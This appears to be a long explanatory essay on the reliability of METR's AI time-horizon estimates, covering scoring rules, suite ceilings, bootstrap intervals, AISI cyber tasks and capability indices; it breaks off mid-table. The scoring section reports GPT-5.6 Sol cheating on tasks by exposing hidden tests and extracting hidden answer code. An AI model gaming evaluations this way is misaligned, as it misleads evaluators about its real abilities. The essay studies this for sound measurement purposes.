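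In METR's comparison, the maintainers of a code repository were 5 to 18 times faster than contractors, which is the best evidence that the choice of people matters. *Two red-team critiques of METR's research on long tasks* connects this gap to the design of the whole suite, in which people work in restricted environments with as little background knowledge as the agents. This effect is larger than any plausible difference between METR's network and other engineers.

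If METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest baseliners, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short compared with the times for easy tasks. ErnestScribbler could not test for this possible bias and asked METR for the data.

### Errors in scoring

The pass-and-fail record also contains errors. When METR revised its original suite of 170 tasks, it removed 15 and changed the definitions of another 40, mostly because of confusing instructions, faulty scoring programs, and tasks that were easy to pass by cheating. It also revised the human times of 26 tasks.

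Cheating became the main problem when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on TH1.1 in June 2026. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed the task's secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same type of scaffold.

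The horizon depends almost entirely on how one counts these runs:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The upper end of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work. Each interval also excludes the other rule's estimate, since 71 hours is above the first interval's upper end of 40 and 11.3 hours is below the second's lower end of 13. One row alone would not show how much the estimate depends on the scoring rule.

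### Why one rule can move the estimate so far

Rearranging the success curve shows how this happens. If an agent has a success rate *p* on tasks of length *t*, its 50% horizon is

h = t · (p/(1 − p))^(1/β)

The fraction p/(1 − p) is the odds of success. Suppose an agent makes one run on each of 30 tasks that take people 16 hours. It passes 12 honestly, fails 6 honestly and cheats on the other 12. These are invented numbers, but they give a similar pattern:

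| Treatment of cheating runs | Success rate | Odds | Horizon, β = 0.6 | Horizon, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 40% | 0.67 | 8 hours | 11 hours |
| Leave out | 67% | 2 | 51 hours | 32 hours |
| Count as successes | 80% | 4 | 161 hours | 64 hours |

The success rate doubles from the first row to the last, but the odds of success increase sixfold. A flat curve magnifies the effect of this increase on the time horizon, because tasks must be much longer to bring the success rate back down to 50%.

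The effect grows as failures become rare. If an agent passes 28 of 30 tasks, its odds of success are 14 to 1. One more success raises the odds to 29 to 1, which more than triples the horizon at a slope of 0.6. If the agent passes all 30, the formula gives no finite horizon.

This problem affects an agent with a one-hour horizon much less, because the agent fails most of the long tasks under any scoring rule. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the disputed runs include attempts at the long tasks that would normally constrain the curve. When METR left out the cheating runs, it had no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The estimates of 71 and 270 hours are also extrapolations from the curve, because they are far longer than the longest task in the suite.

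### Which rule is best

Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model could not have solved the task honestly, which will sometimes be false, while counting it as success treats finding the answer key as doing the work. If METR caught every case, the model's horizon for honest work would be between the two resulting estimates. Any cheating that METR missed would make even the lower estimate too high.

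Leaving out the disputed runs is neutral only if the model would have done as well on those tasks as on others of the same length. A model probably cheats more often when it can't find an honest solution. In that case the remaining tasks are the easier ones, and the 71-hour estimate is too high.

Fixing the loopholes and rerunning the tasks would be better. METR thinks the prompts and the wording of the instructions also affect how often models cheat, so telling models more clearly not to cheat might recover some of the missing data.

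METR regards none of the three numbers as a robust measurement. It used benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models in software and research. That is a sensible way to judge one model, and it favours the lower estimate. But because METR used the trend to interpret the result, the result is not independent evidence that the trend continued.

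## Models that reached the end of the task suite

GPT-5.6 Sol's estimate could be 11 hours or more than 270 because the model honestly failed so few long tasks that the estimate depended on how the disputed runs were scored. On ordinary benchmarks, scores level off near the maximum when models get this good. Lee gives the example of MMLU, a general-knowledge test on which GPT-3 scored 43.9% and GPT-4 scored 86.4%. Since 2024 the leading models have all scored between 88% and 93%, and about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so there is little left to gain. A time horizon has no maximum, so when an agent fails very few tasks, its estimate can be almost any large number.

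### Why the upper limit disappears first

Suppose a suite has five tasks, which take people 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours. An agent makes one run on each, and we fix the slope at 1. The best estimate is then the horizon at which the predicted number of successes equals the actual number:

h/(h + 1) + h/(h + 2) + h/(h + 4) + h/(h + 8) + h/(h + 16) = number of tasks passed

| Tasks passed | Estimated 50% horizon |
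|---|---|
| 1 hour | 46 minutes |
| 1 and 2 hours | 2 hours 26 minutes |
| 1, 2 and 4 hours | 6 hours 35 minutes |
| 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours | 21 hours |
| All five | No finite estimate |

Each fraction on the left is below 1 for any finite *h*, so the sum cannot reach five. The fit keeps improving as *h* grows, so no finite *h* fits best.

The perfect record is still evidence about the lower limit. An agent with a six-hour horizon would have only a 4.5% chance of passing all five tasks, so horizons much shorter than that are unlikely. But the chance is 97% for a 1,000-hour horizon and 99.7% for a 10,000-hour one, and no result on these five tasks could distinguish the two. That would require failures on longer tasks. The lower limit is also weaker than the task lengths might suggest, since an agent with a horizon well below 16 hours can pass a 16-hour task.

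A task suite also has a limit at the bottom, where an agent that fails every task has no estimate above zero. METR solved that problem for early models by writing tasks that take a few seconds, but it needs tasks that take days to solve the equivalent problem at the top.

### Resampling with almost no failures

If the agent passes the first four tasks and fails the 16-hour one, its estimated time horizon is 21 hours. Each bootstrap round draws five tasks with replacement, and 33% of rounds leave out the failed task. Those rounds contain only successes, so they have no finite estimate. Because they make up more than 2.5% of rounds, the 95% interval has no upper end. Its lower end is about four and a half hours, because some rounds draw the failed task three times or more.

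A bigger suite doesn't remove the problem if the failures are concentrated in a few places. With *n* task families, of which the agent fails *k* and passes the rest, a round misses every failure with probability

(1 − k/n)^n, or roughly e^(−k)

When the 79 task families in TH1.1 are resampled by bootstrap, the chance that a resample includes none of the families an agent failed is 4.7% if it failed three and 1.6% if it failed four. A resample with no failures gives no finite time horizon. If an agent failed only three families, more than 2.5% of resamples would have no finite horizon, so its 95% confidence interval would have no upper limit, however many tasks it had passed.

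Real agents also fail a few easy tasks, which usually keeps the estimate finite but doesn't make it meaningful. If a round contains failures on short tasks and hardly any on long ones, the fitted curve is nearly flat. A curve that gives 95% success on one-hour tasks falls to 50% at 135 hours if its slope is 0.6, but at about 18,000 hours, or nine years of full-time work, if its slope is 0.3. Rounds like this probably explain why one of the intervals for GPT-5.6 Sol ended at 11,400 hours.

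### Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview

METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its results on 20 February 2026. It now estimates the model's time horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. The estimate is 2.4 times the lower end, while the upper end is 5.5 times the estimate and more than twice as long as any task in TH1.1. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes the fit for this model as depending less on data and more on assumptions than the fits for other models, because Opus 4.6 was then the closest to the end of the suite.

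Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task might change an estimate of 14.5 hours to something like 8 or 20. (The higher 14.5-hour figure apparently predates METR's correction of the penalty on steep slopes.) He was speaking in a podcast interview, not reporting a calculation, but a change of that size is believable. By the earlier rule of thumb, turning one failure into a success among 31 tasks near the horizon raises the estimate by about 24% at a slope of 0.6. The rule assumes a fixed slope, but near the ceiling one result can also change the slope.

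Opus 4.6's estimate was twice that of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, which had come out two months earlier. People read this as a sudden jump, but METR staff asked them not to. David Rein wrote on Twitter, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The interval for Opus 4.6 includes a value half the size of its estimate.

On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with TH1.1. METR published a figure of "at least 16 hours" for the model, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours.

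"At least 16 hours" makes more sense as a decision not to give a specific estimate. The fitted curve crossed 50% somewhere above 16 hours, in the range where METR no longer trusted its measurements, so METR reported the start of that range. The result does not establish with 95% confidence that the horizon is 16 hours or more, because the interval starts at 8.5 hours.

This region starts at 16 hours, even though the longest tasks take about 30, because a suite stops being useful well before an agent's horizon reaches the length of the suite's longest task. An agent with a 16-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6 would still pass about 41% of 30-hour tasks, so the suite has no tasks that it would fail nearly every time. Its success rate wouldn't drop to 20% until tasks took about 160 hours, or 64 hours if the slope were 1. This limit comes sooner for agents with flatter curves.

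The interval for Mythos Preview is also narrower than the one for Opus 4.6, although Mythos Preview is nearer the ceiling. Its upper end is 6.5 times its lower end, compared with 13 times for Opus 4.6. A steeper success curve could explain this. By the rule of thumb, a slope of 0.83 instead of 0.6 would be enough, and a model that makes fewer mistakes on easy tasks would tend to have a steeper curve. The upper end, 55 hours, is still untested because METR had no tasks between 30 and 55 hours. The bootstrap assumes that the logistic curve continues unchanged through that gap.

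METR's staff had anticipated the problem. In an informal poll, about a dozen of them gave an average probability of 68% that the leading 50% horizon would pass 16 hours by the end of 2026. They gave a lower probability, around 60%, that METR would still be reporting a comparable figure by then, because the suite had too few tasks longer than eight hours.

As Nguyen and Fithian note, the chart of horizons on TH1.1 ended with Mythos Preview. METR publishes a horizon for a public model only when it is confident in the estimate, though it also skips some models for lack of staff time. It published none for Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. A ceiling removes the strongest models first, which matters for any analysis that uses only the published points. The new tasks that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November are METR's attempt to raise the ceiling.

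### How to show such a result

In April 2026, after the results for Opus 4.6 and before those for Mythos Preview, critics accused METR of presenting its uncertainty misleadingly. Their main complaint was that the chart cut off the upper part of the interval for Opus 4.6. Readers could see that the model's estimate was well above the earlier ones, but not that its true time horizon could be much higher still. The critics also thought the intervals were too wide for the chart to be much use over short periods. For example, the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, though the critics considered Claude 3.5 Sonnet obviously better.

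A METR employee replied that differences between models are generally significant despite the overlap, because all the models attempt the same tasks. He thought the real fix was probably to present the uncertainty better. He also agreed that TH1.1 could no longer measure Opus 4.6's 50% horizon accurately.

He is right about GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because the suite has plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than their horizons. The argument is weaker near the ceiling. If two models both pass nearly all the long tasks, a paired comparison depends on the one or two tasks where they differ, and it gives no information about longer tasks that neither has attempted. We might learn that one model is better on this suite without learning whether its horizon is 20% longer or five times as long.

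The critics' complaint about the cropped chart is fair, and the chart is easy to fix. It can mark a model beyond the ceiling with an arrow pointing up from a lower limit, as is common for measurements that exceed an instrument's range. METR described Mythos Preview in a similar way, although 16 hours was the limit of the task suite and the lower limit for the model was 8.5 hours.

### Whether the 80% horizon still had room

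After METR published the Mythos Preview result, the forecaster Peter Wildeford worried that the model had "broken" the chart. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called this a red herring in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. He argued that the suite had reached its ceiling only at the arbitrary level of 50% success, that it had plenty of room left at 80% and more at 95%, and that reliability is what matters for most uses of AI.

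The 80% horizon of Opus 4.6 is a little over an hour, and TH1.1 has many tasks both shorter and longer than that. One could estimate this horizon from those tasks alone, without extrapolating past the end of the suite.

METR takes its published 80% horizons from the same fitted curve as its 50% horizons. By the critics' count, Opus 4.6 succeeded on 94% of attempts at tasks of between 16 minutes and about an hour. The fitted curve, with a slope of 0.6, predicts about 87% for a task in the middle of that range. This comparison is rough, since the critics may not have weighted task families as METR does, but it suggests that the curve was too flat and the 80% horizon too short. Problems at the top of the suite could therefore affect the 80% horizon, even though the suite included the tasks needed to measure it.

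The 95% horizon is still below the task suite's ceiling, but its estimate is imprecise because it depends heavily on the slope. With a 50% horizon of 12 hours, the 95% horizon would be about 5 minutes at a slope of 0.6 and 27 minutes at a slope of 0.9.

The task suite's headroom at the 80% success level is also temporary. If a model's 80% horizon is a tenth of its 50% horizon, and both double every four months, the 80% horizon will reach the current 50% horizon in about 13 months. In cybersecurity, a British government institute had already run out of tasks long enough to measure 80% horizons.

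### The UK AI Security Institute's cyber tasks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. Its main set of tasks, the narrow cyber suite, covers skills such as reverse engineering and attacking websites. AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. The longest task takes 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more.

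AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, focuses on the 80% horizon. In AISI's set-up, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. In February, AISI had estimated that the horizons of leading models were doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then far exceeded that trend. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 completed five of the six on every attempt.

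This is the same situation as in the toy suite, with six tasks at the top and almost no failures. AISI reported large upper error bars for both models and explained that its tasks were too short to show how quickly the models' reliability would fall on longer ones.

Six successes at these lengths are too few to prove even 80% reliability. An agent with exactly an 80% chance on each of six independent tasks would pass all six 26% of the time, and one with a 61% chance would still do so 5% of the time. Repeating the same six tasks adds little evidence, because agents usually pass a given task on METR's suite either always or never. The lower limit on the 80% horizon therefore depends heavily on the shorter tasks and the shape of the curve.

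AISI could produce these estimates only by limiting models to 2.5 million tokens per task. Some of its other tests allow up to 100 million. Without the limit, success rates were too high to calculate horizons. GPT-5.5, for instance, solved the sixth long task on every attempt once AISI removed the limit.

A token cap like this keeps some failures in the data, which makes it possible to estimate an upper limit, but that limit applies only to what the model can do with a small budget. AISI accepts that the cap understates the models' abilities, and argues that it makes results comparable over time. That is only partly true, because AISI also finds that recent models gain the most from extra tokens, so the cap holds them back more than older models. METR instead checks that each model had enough tokens, which avoids this bias but leaves fewer failures near the top of the task suite.

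AISI's chart shows the middle 50% and 95% of each model's bootstrap results as shaded ranges, so the long upper tail is visible. AISI also gave a separate doubling time for the period before the two models that broke from its trend, and said it was unclear whether they were an isolated jump or part of a faster trend.

AISI also used evidence from outside the suite: two cyber ranges, simulated company networks that a model has to attack in many steps. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed the first range in 6 of 10 attempts and the second in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed the first in 3 of 10. The models failed often enough on the ranges to show differences between them, and the results make it less likely that the high scores on the narrow suite were a fluke. AISI doesn't calculate time horizons from the ranges because two are too few.

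### A ceiling below one hour

Models can also reach the end of a task suite when their time horizons are short. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* measures how long a task OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can do without writing out any reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), before it answers. The model scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, compared with 4 for GPT-5.5, and the success curve became less suitable for describing the results.

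The estimated 50% horizon was between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably 15 to 40 minutes. Even the narrower range spans a factor of 2.7. An AISI estimate of 30 minutes, based only on mathematics tasks, falls inside it. Astra could presumably do much longer tasks if allowed to reason in writing, but this suite would not have helped measure how much longer.

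## Longer task suites and estimates from other benchmarks

The obvious remedy for a suite ceiling is a suite with longer tasks. METR introduced one in January 2026, when it replaced TH1 with TH1.1, and it reported results on further tasks, TH2, in November. METR ran some of the same models on both TH1 and TH1.1, so a large difference between a model's two horizons must come mostly from the tasks.

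### From TH1 to TH1.1

METR added 73 tasks and removed 15, which left 155 tasks common to both suites. All the new tasks came from HCAST. METR had not used them in the original paper, but they had since passed its quality checks. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

The added long tasks narrowed Claude Opus 4.5's interval by 40% on the log scale and lowered its upper end from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. By the earlier rule of thumb, going from 14 to 31 tasks near the horizon should narrow an interval by about 33%. Most other models' intervals narrowed much less. The upper end of GPT-5's interval is 4.1 times the lower end on both suites, perhaps because its estimated horizon moved up into a range with fewer tasks.

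| Agent | Horizon on TH1 (minutes) | Horizon on TH1.1 (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110 to 1,268) | 320 (170 to 729) | +11% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68 to 281) | 214 (117 to 480) | +55% |
| o3 | 94 (48 to 165) | 121 (74 to 201) | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 (44 to 144) | 101 (58 to 170) | +18% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28 to 94) | 60 (32 to 106) | +7% |
| GPT-4 1106 (November 2023) | 8.5 (4.0 to 16.1) | 3.6 (1.6 to 7.5) | −57% |
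| GPT-4 0314 (March 2023) | 5.4 (2.5 to 10.3) | 3.5 (1.6 to 6.9) | −35% |

Both columns predate the correction of March 2026, in which METR removed the penalty on steep slopes, but the same penalty applied to both.

The new suite lowered the estimated horizons of weak models and raised those of strong ones. As a result, GPT-5's horizon rose from 16 to 59 times that of GPT-4 1106, and METR's estimate of growth since 2023 also rose.

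METR notes that the new estimates generally fall within the old confidence intervals. An exception is GPT-4 1106, whose new estimate of 3.6 minutes is just below the old lower bound of 4.0. Falling within the old interval is an easy test to pass, because the interval allows for an entirely new set of tasks, while TH1.1 kept most of the old ones.

If all tasks were independent, equally informative and from the same population, the overlap between the two suites would make the typical change in an estimate roughly 60% of the standard error on TH1. By that standard, the shifts for GPT-5 and GPT-4 0314 are about two standard deviations from zero, and the shift for GPT-4 1106 is almost four. This calculation exaggerates how unusual the shifts are, because it ignores task families, METR's revisions to 53 of the shared tasks, and random variation between runs. Even so, chance is unlikely to explain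 the fall in GPT-4 1106's estimate.

The change of software platform is another suspect, as METR moved from Vivaria to Inspect at the same time. METR tested three models on both suites with both platforms, which makes it possible to separate the two effects:

| Agent | TH1, Vivaria | TH1.1, Vivaria | TH1, Inspect | TH1.1, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6 minutes | 6.0 minutes | 5 minutes |
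| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 56 minutes | 59 minutes | 57 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 116 minutes | 78 minutes | 119 minutes |

On either platform, the new tasks lowered GPT-4o's horizon, raised o3's and left Claude 3.7 Sonnet's about the same. The wider gap between weak and strong models therefore comes at least partly from the new tasks. Some of the new or revised short tasks may be unusually hard for their length, and some of the long ones unusually easy. If the lengths of the longest tasks were overestimated, that would also raise the horizons of strong models.

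The change for the GPT-4 models may be smaller than it looks, because their horizons are in or near the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes.

### Why new tasks change what METR is estimating

A horizon depends on both the agent and the population of tasks, so the same agent can have a different horizon on a new pool of tasks.

Suppose an agent passes half of the four-hour tasks in an old suite. METR adds the same number of new four-hour tasks, and the agent passes 70% of those. Its success rate on four-hour tasks is now 60%. If the same thing happens at every length, the horizon rises from four hours to six with a fitted slope of 1, or to about eight with a slope of 0.6.

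The first horizon is correct for the old tasks and the second for the mixture. With a slope of 1, adding thousands more of the new tasks would move the estimate towards nine hours, the agent's horizon on the new tasks alone, rather than back to four hours. Enlarging a suite reduces sampling error, but the estimate moves towards the horizon for the kind of task being added.

METR accepts this point. It thinks the tasks it added in January probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and it attributes this to updating the pool without rigid selection criteria. It considered TH1.1 enough of an improvement overall to justify a slight change in the quantity being measured. That seems reasonable for measuring current models, but it makes comparisons with older models harder.

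The best way to compare two suites is to run the same models on both, but METR did this for only 14 of the 33 models with TH1 estimates. Developers had withdrawn some of the others. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed major changes to the agent software, and some models were too far behind the leaders to be worth the effort. METR's long-run chart therefore combines TH1 estimates for the three oldest models with TH1.1 estimates for later ones. As companies retire more models, fewer will be available for comparing each new suite with earlier ones.

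Nguyen and Fithian propose a different chart that would make such changes easier to see. It has seven lines showing agents' predicted success rates on tasks of 15 seconds, 1 minute, 4 minutes, 15 minutes, 1 hour, 4 hours and 16 hours, instead of one horizon per agent. An agent near the ceiling may have no reliable horizon but still have a fairly well-measured success rate on four-hour tasks. However, exponential growth is harder to see on this chart, and its scale is less intuitive than hours.

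### The November 2026 results

On 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that the capabilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that leading models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. That is about 40 hours, which is longer than any task in TH1.1 and more than three times METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. The figure is second-hand and too imprecise for close comparisons with earlier horizons.

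If the figure is a 50% horizon, one can calculate how long a suite's tasks must be to bracket it. With a slope of 0.6, a model with a 40-hour horizon would pass about 30% of tasks that take a person 160 hours, or four working weeks, and 20% of tasks that take about 400 hours, or ten weeks. With a slope of 1, its success rate would fall to 20% at four weeks. A suite whose longest tasks take two or three weeks could therefore have the same problem measuring such a model as TH1.1 had with Claude Mythos Preview.

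According to Newsroom America, the lengths of the added tasks are estimates. If they are as noisy as the estimates Barry studied, a task estimated at 40 hours has an 80% range of about 10 to 150 hours. A shared tendency to misjudge week-long projects would matter more than this noise, because it would shift every horizon near that length.

METR also tested models on work that depends on judgement. In one exercise, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR chose such tasks because automating AI research would involve judgement as well as coding. For example, a researcher has to decide which experiments are worth running.

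The models produced no useful designs, which gives only an upper limit on their abilities, just as a perfect score gives only a lower limit. If METR had scored 20 independent designs, for example, a true success rate of up to 14% would still be compatible with 20 failures. The exercise also can't rank the models, because a slightly better model could produce nothing useful too and get the same score.

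The contrast with coding plausibly comes from how models are trained. Developers rely partly on reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training strengthens whatever leads to high scores. This works well in coding and mathematics because a program can check the results. It is harder to apply to tasks like choosing a research direction, where success is hard to define and may take months to confirm.

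METR has to score thousands of runs, so it also prefers tasks that a program can check. This tilts its suites towards the work that developers can most easily train models to do. The horizons can still be right for that work, but the tilt is a reason to expect models to succeed less often on other work of the same length. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and incoming professor at UC Berkeley, welcomed the more creative evaluations and was not surprised that the models did badly on open-ended tasks.

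### The cost of timing people

A commenter on *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, a post about METR's benchmark, wrote that even the incomplete set of baselines for HCAST and RE-Bench had taken several researcher-years. The commenter expected tasks to become exponentially harder to build and time as they get longer.

At $75 an hour, the middle of METR's past pay range, one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost $12,000 before bonuses. Only about half of the original HCAST and RE-Bench baselines succeeded, so getting four successes per task would take about eight attempts and cost $96,000. For 31 tasks, the total would be about $3 million and 20 years of skilled labour. By the rule of thumb, those 31 tasks would give an interval of a factor of 3.2 each way at a slope of 0.6. The total excludes the cost of writing the tasks, and people would probably fail or give up more often on a month-long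 task than on the existing ones.

The new tasks would also be useful only briefly. Extending a suite from 30 hours to 160 adds about 2.4 doublings of task length. If horizons double every four months, they would grow from 30 hours to 160 in about ten months. A single month-long baseline would take at least a tenth of that time, even with the recruiting already done.

METR can save most of this money, and lose little precision, by having researchers estimate the lengths. When an agent has an even chance of passing a task, the pass-or-fail result contributes a variance of 4/β² to the estimate of log h, before averaging over tasks. Error in the task's recorded length adds its own variance. At a slope of β = 0.6, the pass-or-fail variance is 11.1, and the length variance, using Barry's figure for estimates, is 1.1. Estimated lengths therefore widen the interval by only about 5% compared with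 perfectly known ones.

Writing more long tasks narrows the interval more than timing a few of them very precisely. Timed attempts are still necessary for finding errors that the estimates share. METR could time people on a random sample of the tasks and use the results to correct the estimates for the rest. The sample would have to include some of the longest tasks, because researchers who are good at estimating two-hour tasks may not be good at estimating two-month ones.

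### Which month-long tasks?

Even with unlimited money, METR would have to decide which month-long tasks to include. Software work that takes ten minutes is fairly easy to isolate, but a month of work usually involves other people, changing goals and knowledge of what the organisation has tried before. The commenter on *You're gonna need a bigger boat* pointed out that most tasks of 16 hours or more are not fully self-contained. If METR includes only fully self-contained tasks, its long tasks will be less typical of real work than its short ones.

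Automatic scoring further narrows the choice of tasks. METR's researchers acknowledge in their original paper, which Witkin quotes, that it restricts the format of solutions and tends to make tasks less open-ended, with less need for value judgements. The easiest month-long tasks to score are therefore those like writing a compiler, which has a precise specification and many tests.

Agents are unusually good at this kind of work. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a member of METR's staff, describes agents writing a web browser or a C compiler and porting a very large game, projects that would take people weeks or months. The agents did them imperfectly, but better than a naive reading of their horizons would have suggested. One likely reason is that tests let an agent check each piece before starting the next, which makes a month-long project more like a series of short ones.

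The mix of tasks in a suite could determine the estimated horizon. Suppose an agent passes 70% of month-long projects that come with a full set of tests and 10% of those that don't. If 80% of the projects in a suite come with tests, the agent's success rate is 58%, and its 50% horizon is longer than a month. If only 20% do, its success rate is 22%, and its horizon is much shorter. To choose between these suites, we would need to know what share of month-long work comes with tests, and nobody has a list of all month-long tasks to sample from.

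The same METR employee doubted that the evaluation team could keep creating software tasks from a similar distribution that would measure agents' true horizons through the end of 2026. TH2 and the judgement tasks partly address this problem by including more open-ended work. But an estimate from a different kind of task can't simply extend the old trend line, because estimates depend on the tasks used, which is also why TH1.1 changed the old estimates.

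Human graders could replace the scoring program, though Lee notes that people may disagree about whether someone has done a task well. Grading mistakes would affect the published 50% and 80% horizons differently. If graders give the wrong verdict 10% of the time in both directions, an agent with a true success rate of 50% still measures 50%, but an agent needs a true rate of 87.5% to measure 80%. With a slope of 1, this shortens the 80% horizon by 43%.

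### Inferring horizons from capability indices

New suites take a long time to build, so forecasters also estimate horizons from existing benchmarks. They usually start with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI. The ECI uses an item-response model that treats each benchmark as a test item and estimates benchmark difficulty and model capability from the same table of scores. Nguyen and Fithian explain that the ECI doesn't tie ability to anything like human time. This lets it combine many different benchmarks, but its points have no obvious meaning outside the index.

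Researchers can convert ECI points into hours by fitting a line between ECI score and the logarithm of the METR horizon, using models that have both. Naam's rule of thumb from this fit, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, is that the 80% horizon doubles about every five ECI points. He puts the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at four hours, so a model 20 points higher would have a horizon of about 64 hours.

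The method assumes that the line continues beyond the models METR has measured, where small errors in its slope quickly grow into large errors in the estimated horizon. The model 20 points higher gets 40 hours if a doubling takes six points, but 128 hours if it takes four. The conversion is also based on METR's horizons, so if those are a third too long for the strongest models, the inferred horizons will tend to be too long as well.

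A February 2026 attempt to predict the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 shows how fragile the index can be. Before METR published its result, a forecaster added four newer benchmarks to the ECI data and refitted the index on ten benchmarks of agentic work or difficult reasoning. He then fitted a line to eight models that METR had measured, giving more weight to the most capable ones. The line matched GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 very well, but he had used both models to fit it.

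The first version put Opus 4.6 far above OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, mainly because Opus scored very high on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual reasoning puzzles. This benchmark had the highest difficulty rating of the ten in the index, so a high score implied great ability. The two models shared only one benchmark, a test of command-line work, on which Codex scored 65% and Opus 63%.

Then Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which did even better on ARC-AGI-2. Adding its scores to the data lowered the estimated difficulty of ARC-AGI-2 and raised that of SWE-Bench Pro, a software benchmark. Opus 4.6 fell slightly behind Codex, even though its own scores had not changed, and Gemini 3.1 Pro took the lead with an estimated time horizon of 11 hours. METR's own method avoids this problem because it fits each agent separately.

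The forecaster had distrusted the first result too, because he suspected that Anthropic and OpenAI had chosen flattering scores to publish. His guess for Opus 4.6 was about 8.7 hours, and the average guess among his followers was 7.9. Both guesses are inside METR's interval for the model, so METR's measurement doesn't rule out either.

With only eight models, even a good fit leaves a lot of uncertainty. If the fitted line typically misses by 20%, the 95% prediction interval for a new model is at least a factor of 1.6 each way, and it is wider for a model more capable than all eight. The interval doesn't account for errors in METR's horizons that all eight models share.

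Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's internal capability index instead. Naam reports his estimate that the most powerful available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. This is close to METR's figure of a working week, which is some evidence that the relation between benchmark scores and horizons has held beyond the end of TH1.1. But both estimates are so uncertain that only a very large discrepancy would stand out. Both also depend on work that is easy to check. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that Anthropic's index measures easily verified tasks and may overstate real improvement.

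Inferred horizons also vary with the benchmark. In early 2026, horizons based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, were almost four times as long as METR's. Nguyen and Fithian point to cases where a time horizon is a poor measure. METR found only a weak relation between human time and AI success in video understanding, and Mertens and colleagues found the same across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. If longer tasks aren't reliably harder for AI, an index can rank the models, but converting its points into hours is misleading.

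### Comparing the estimates with work inside AI companies

AI companies have begun to publish how often their agents succeed on the companies' own research tasks. Naam uses these figures to argue that horizons greatly overstate what AI can do in practice. He finds that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure for ambiguous or impossible tasks. The 80% horizons inferred from the ECI are about six hours for Google and nine hours for OpenAI, which are 41 and 33 times as long.

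Some of this gap comes from whose time is measured. METR's human times are for newcomers, who took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers in its comparison. OpenAI's researchers know their projects well, so a job that takes one of them 16 minutes might take a newcomer between one and five hours. Adjusting for this would reduce the 33-fold gap to somewhere between about 2 and 7. Naam mentions that newcomers can take up to ten times as long as experts, and he is right that this alone would not close the gap at 80%.

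OpenAI estimates that in October its agents succeeded on 46% of tasks that take a person two to four hours and 35% of tasks that take four to eight hours. A logistic curve through these two figures has a slope of about 0.66 and reaches 50% at a little over two hours. If Todd's 30 to 40 hours is also a 50% horizon, it is 14 to 18 times as long as this one, which is within the range that METR found between contractors and maintainers.

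The comparison is rough because the models may differ and OpenAI's task lengths are also estimates. One would expect the larger gap at 80% if agents sometimes fail short tasks in real work because of problems that METR's tidy tasks leave out, such as unclear instructions or broken tools. Naam's adjustment is meant to remove such failures, but he acknowledges that its size is uncertain.

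## How far the uncertainty reaches the growth rate

METR's estimate of the growth rate could be right even if its horizons are 15 times too long for work inside AI companies, as long as they were also 15 times too long for earlier models. METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date, and the slope gives the doubling time. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the growth is exponential. They point out that release dates play no part in estimating the horizons, so this growth is an empirical finding.

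### Shared errors and errors that grow with task length

Suppose five models come out four months apart, and each has twice the horizon of the one before:

| Release | Measured horizon | Every horizon halved | Only the latest halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | 1 hour | 30 minutes | 1 hour |
| Month 4 | 2 hours | 1 hour | 2 hours |
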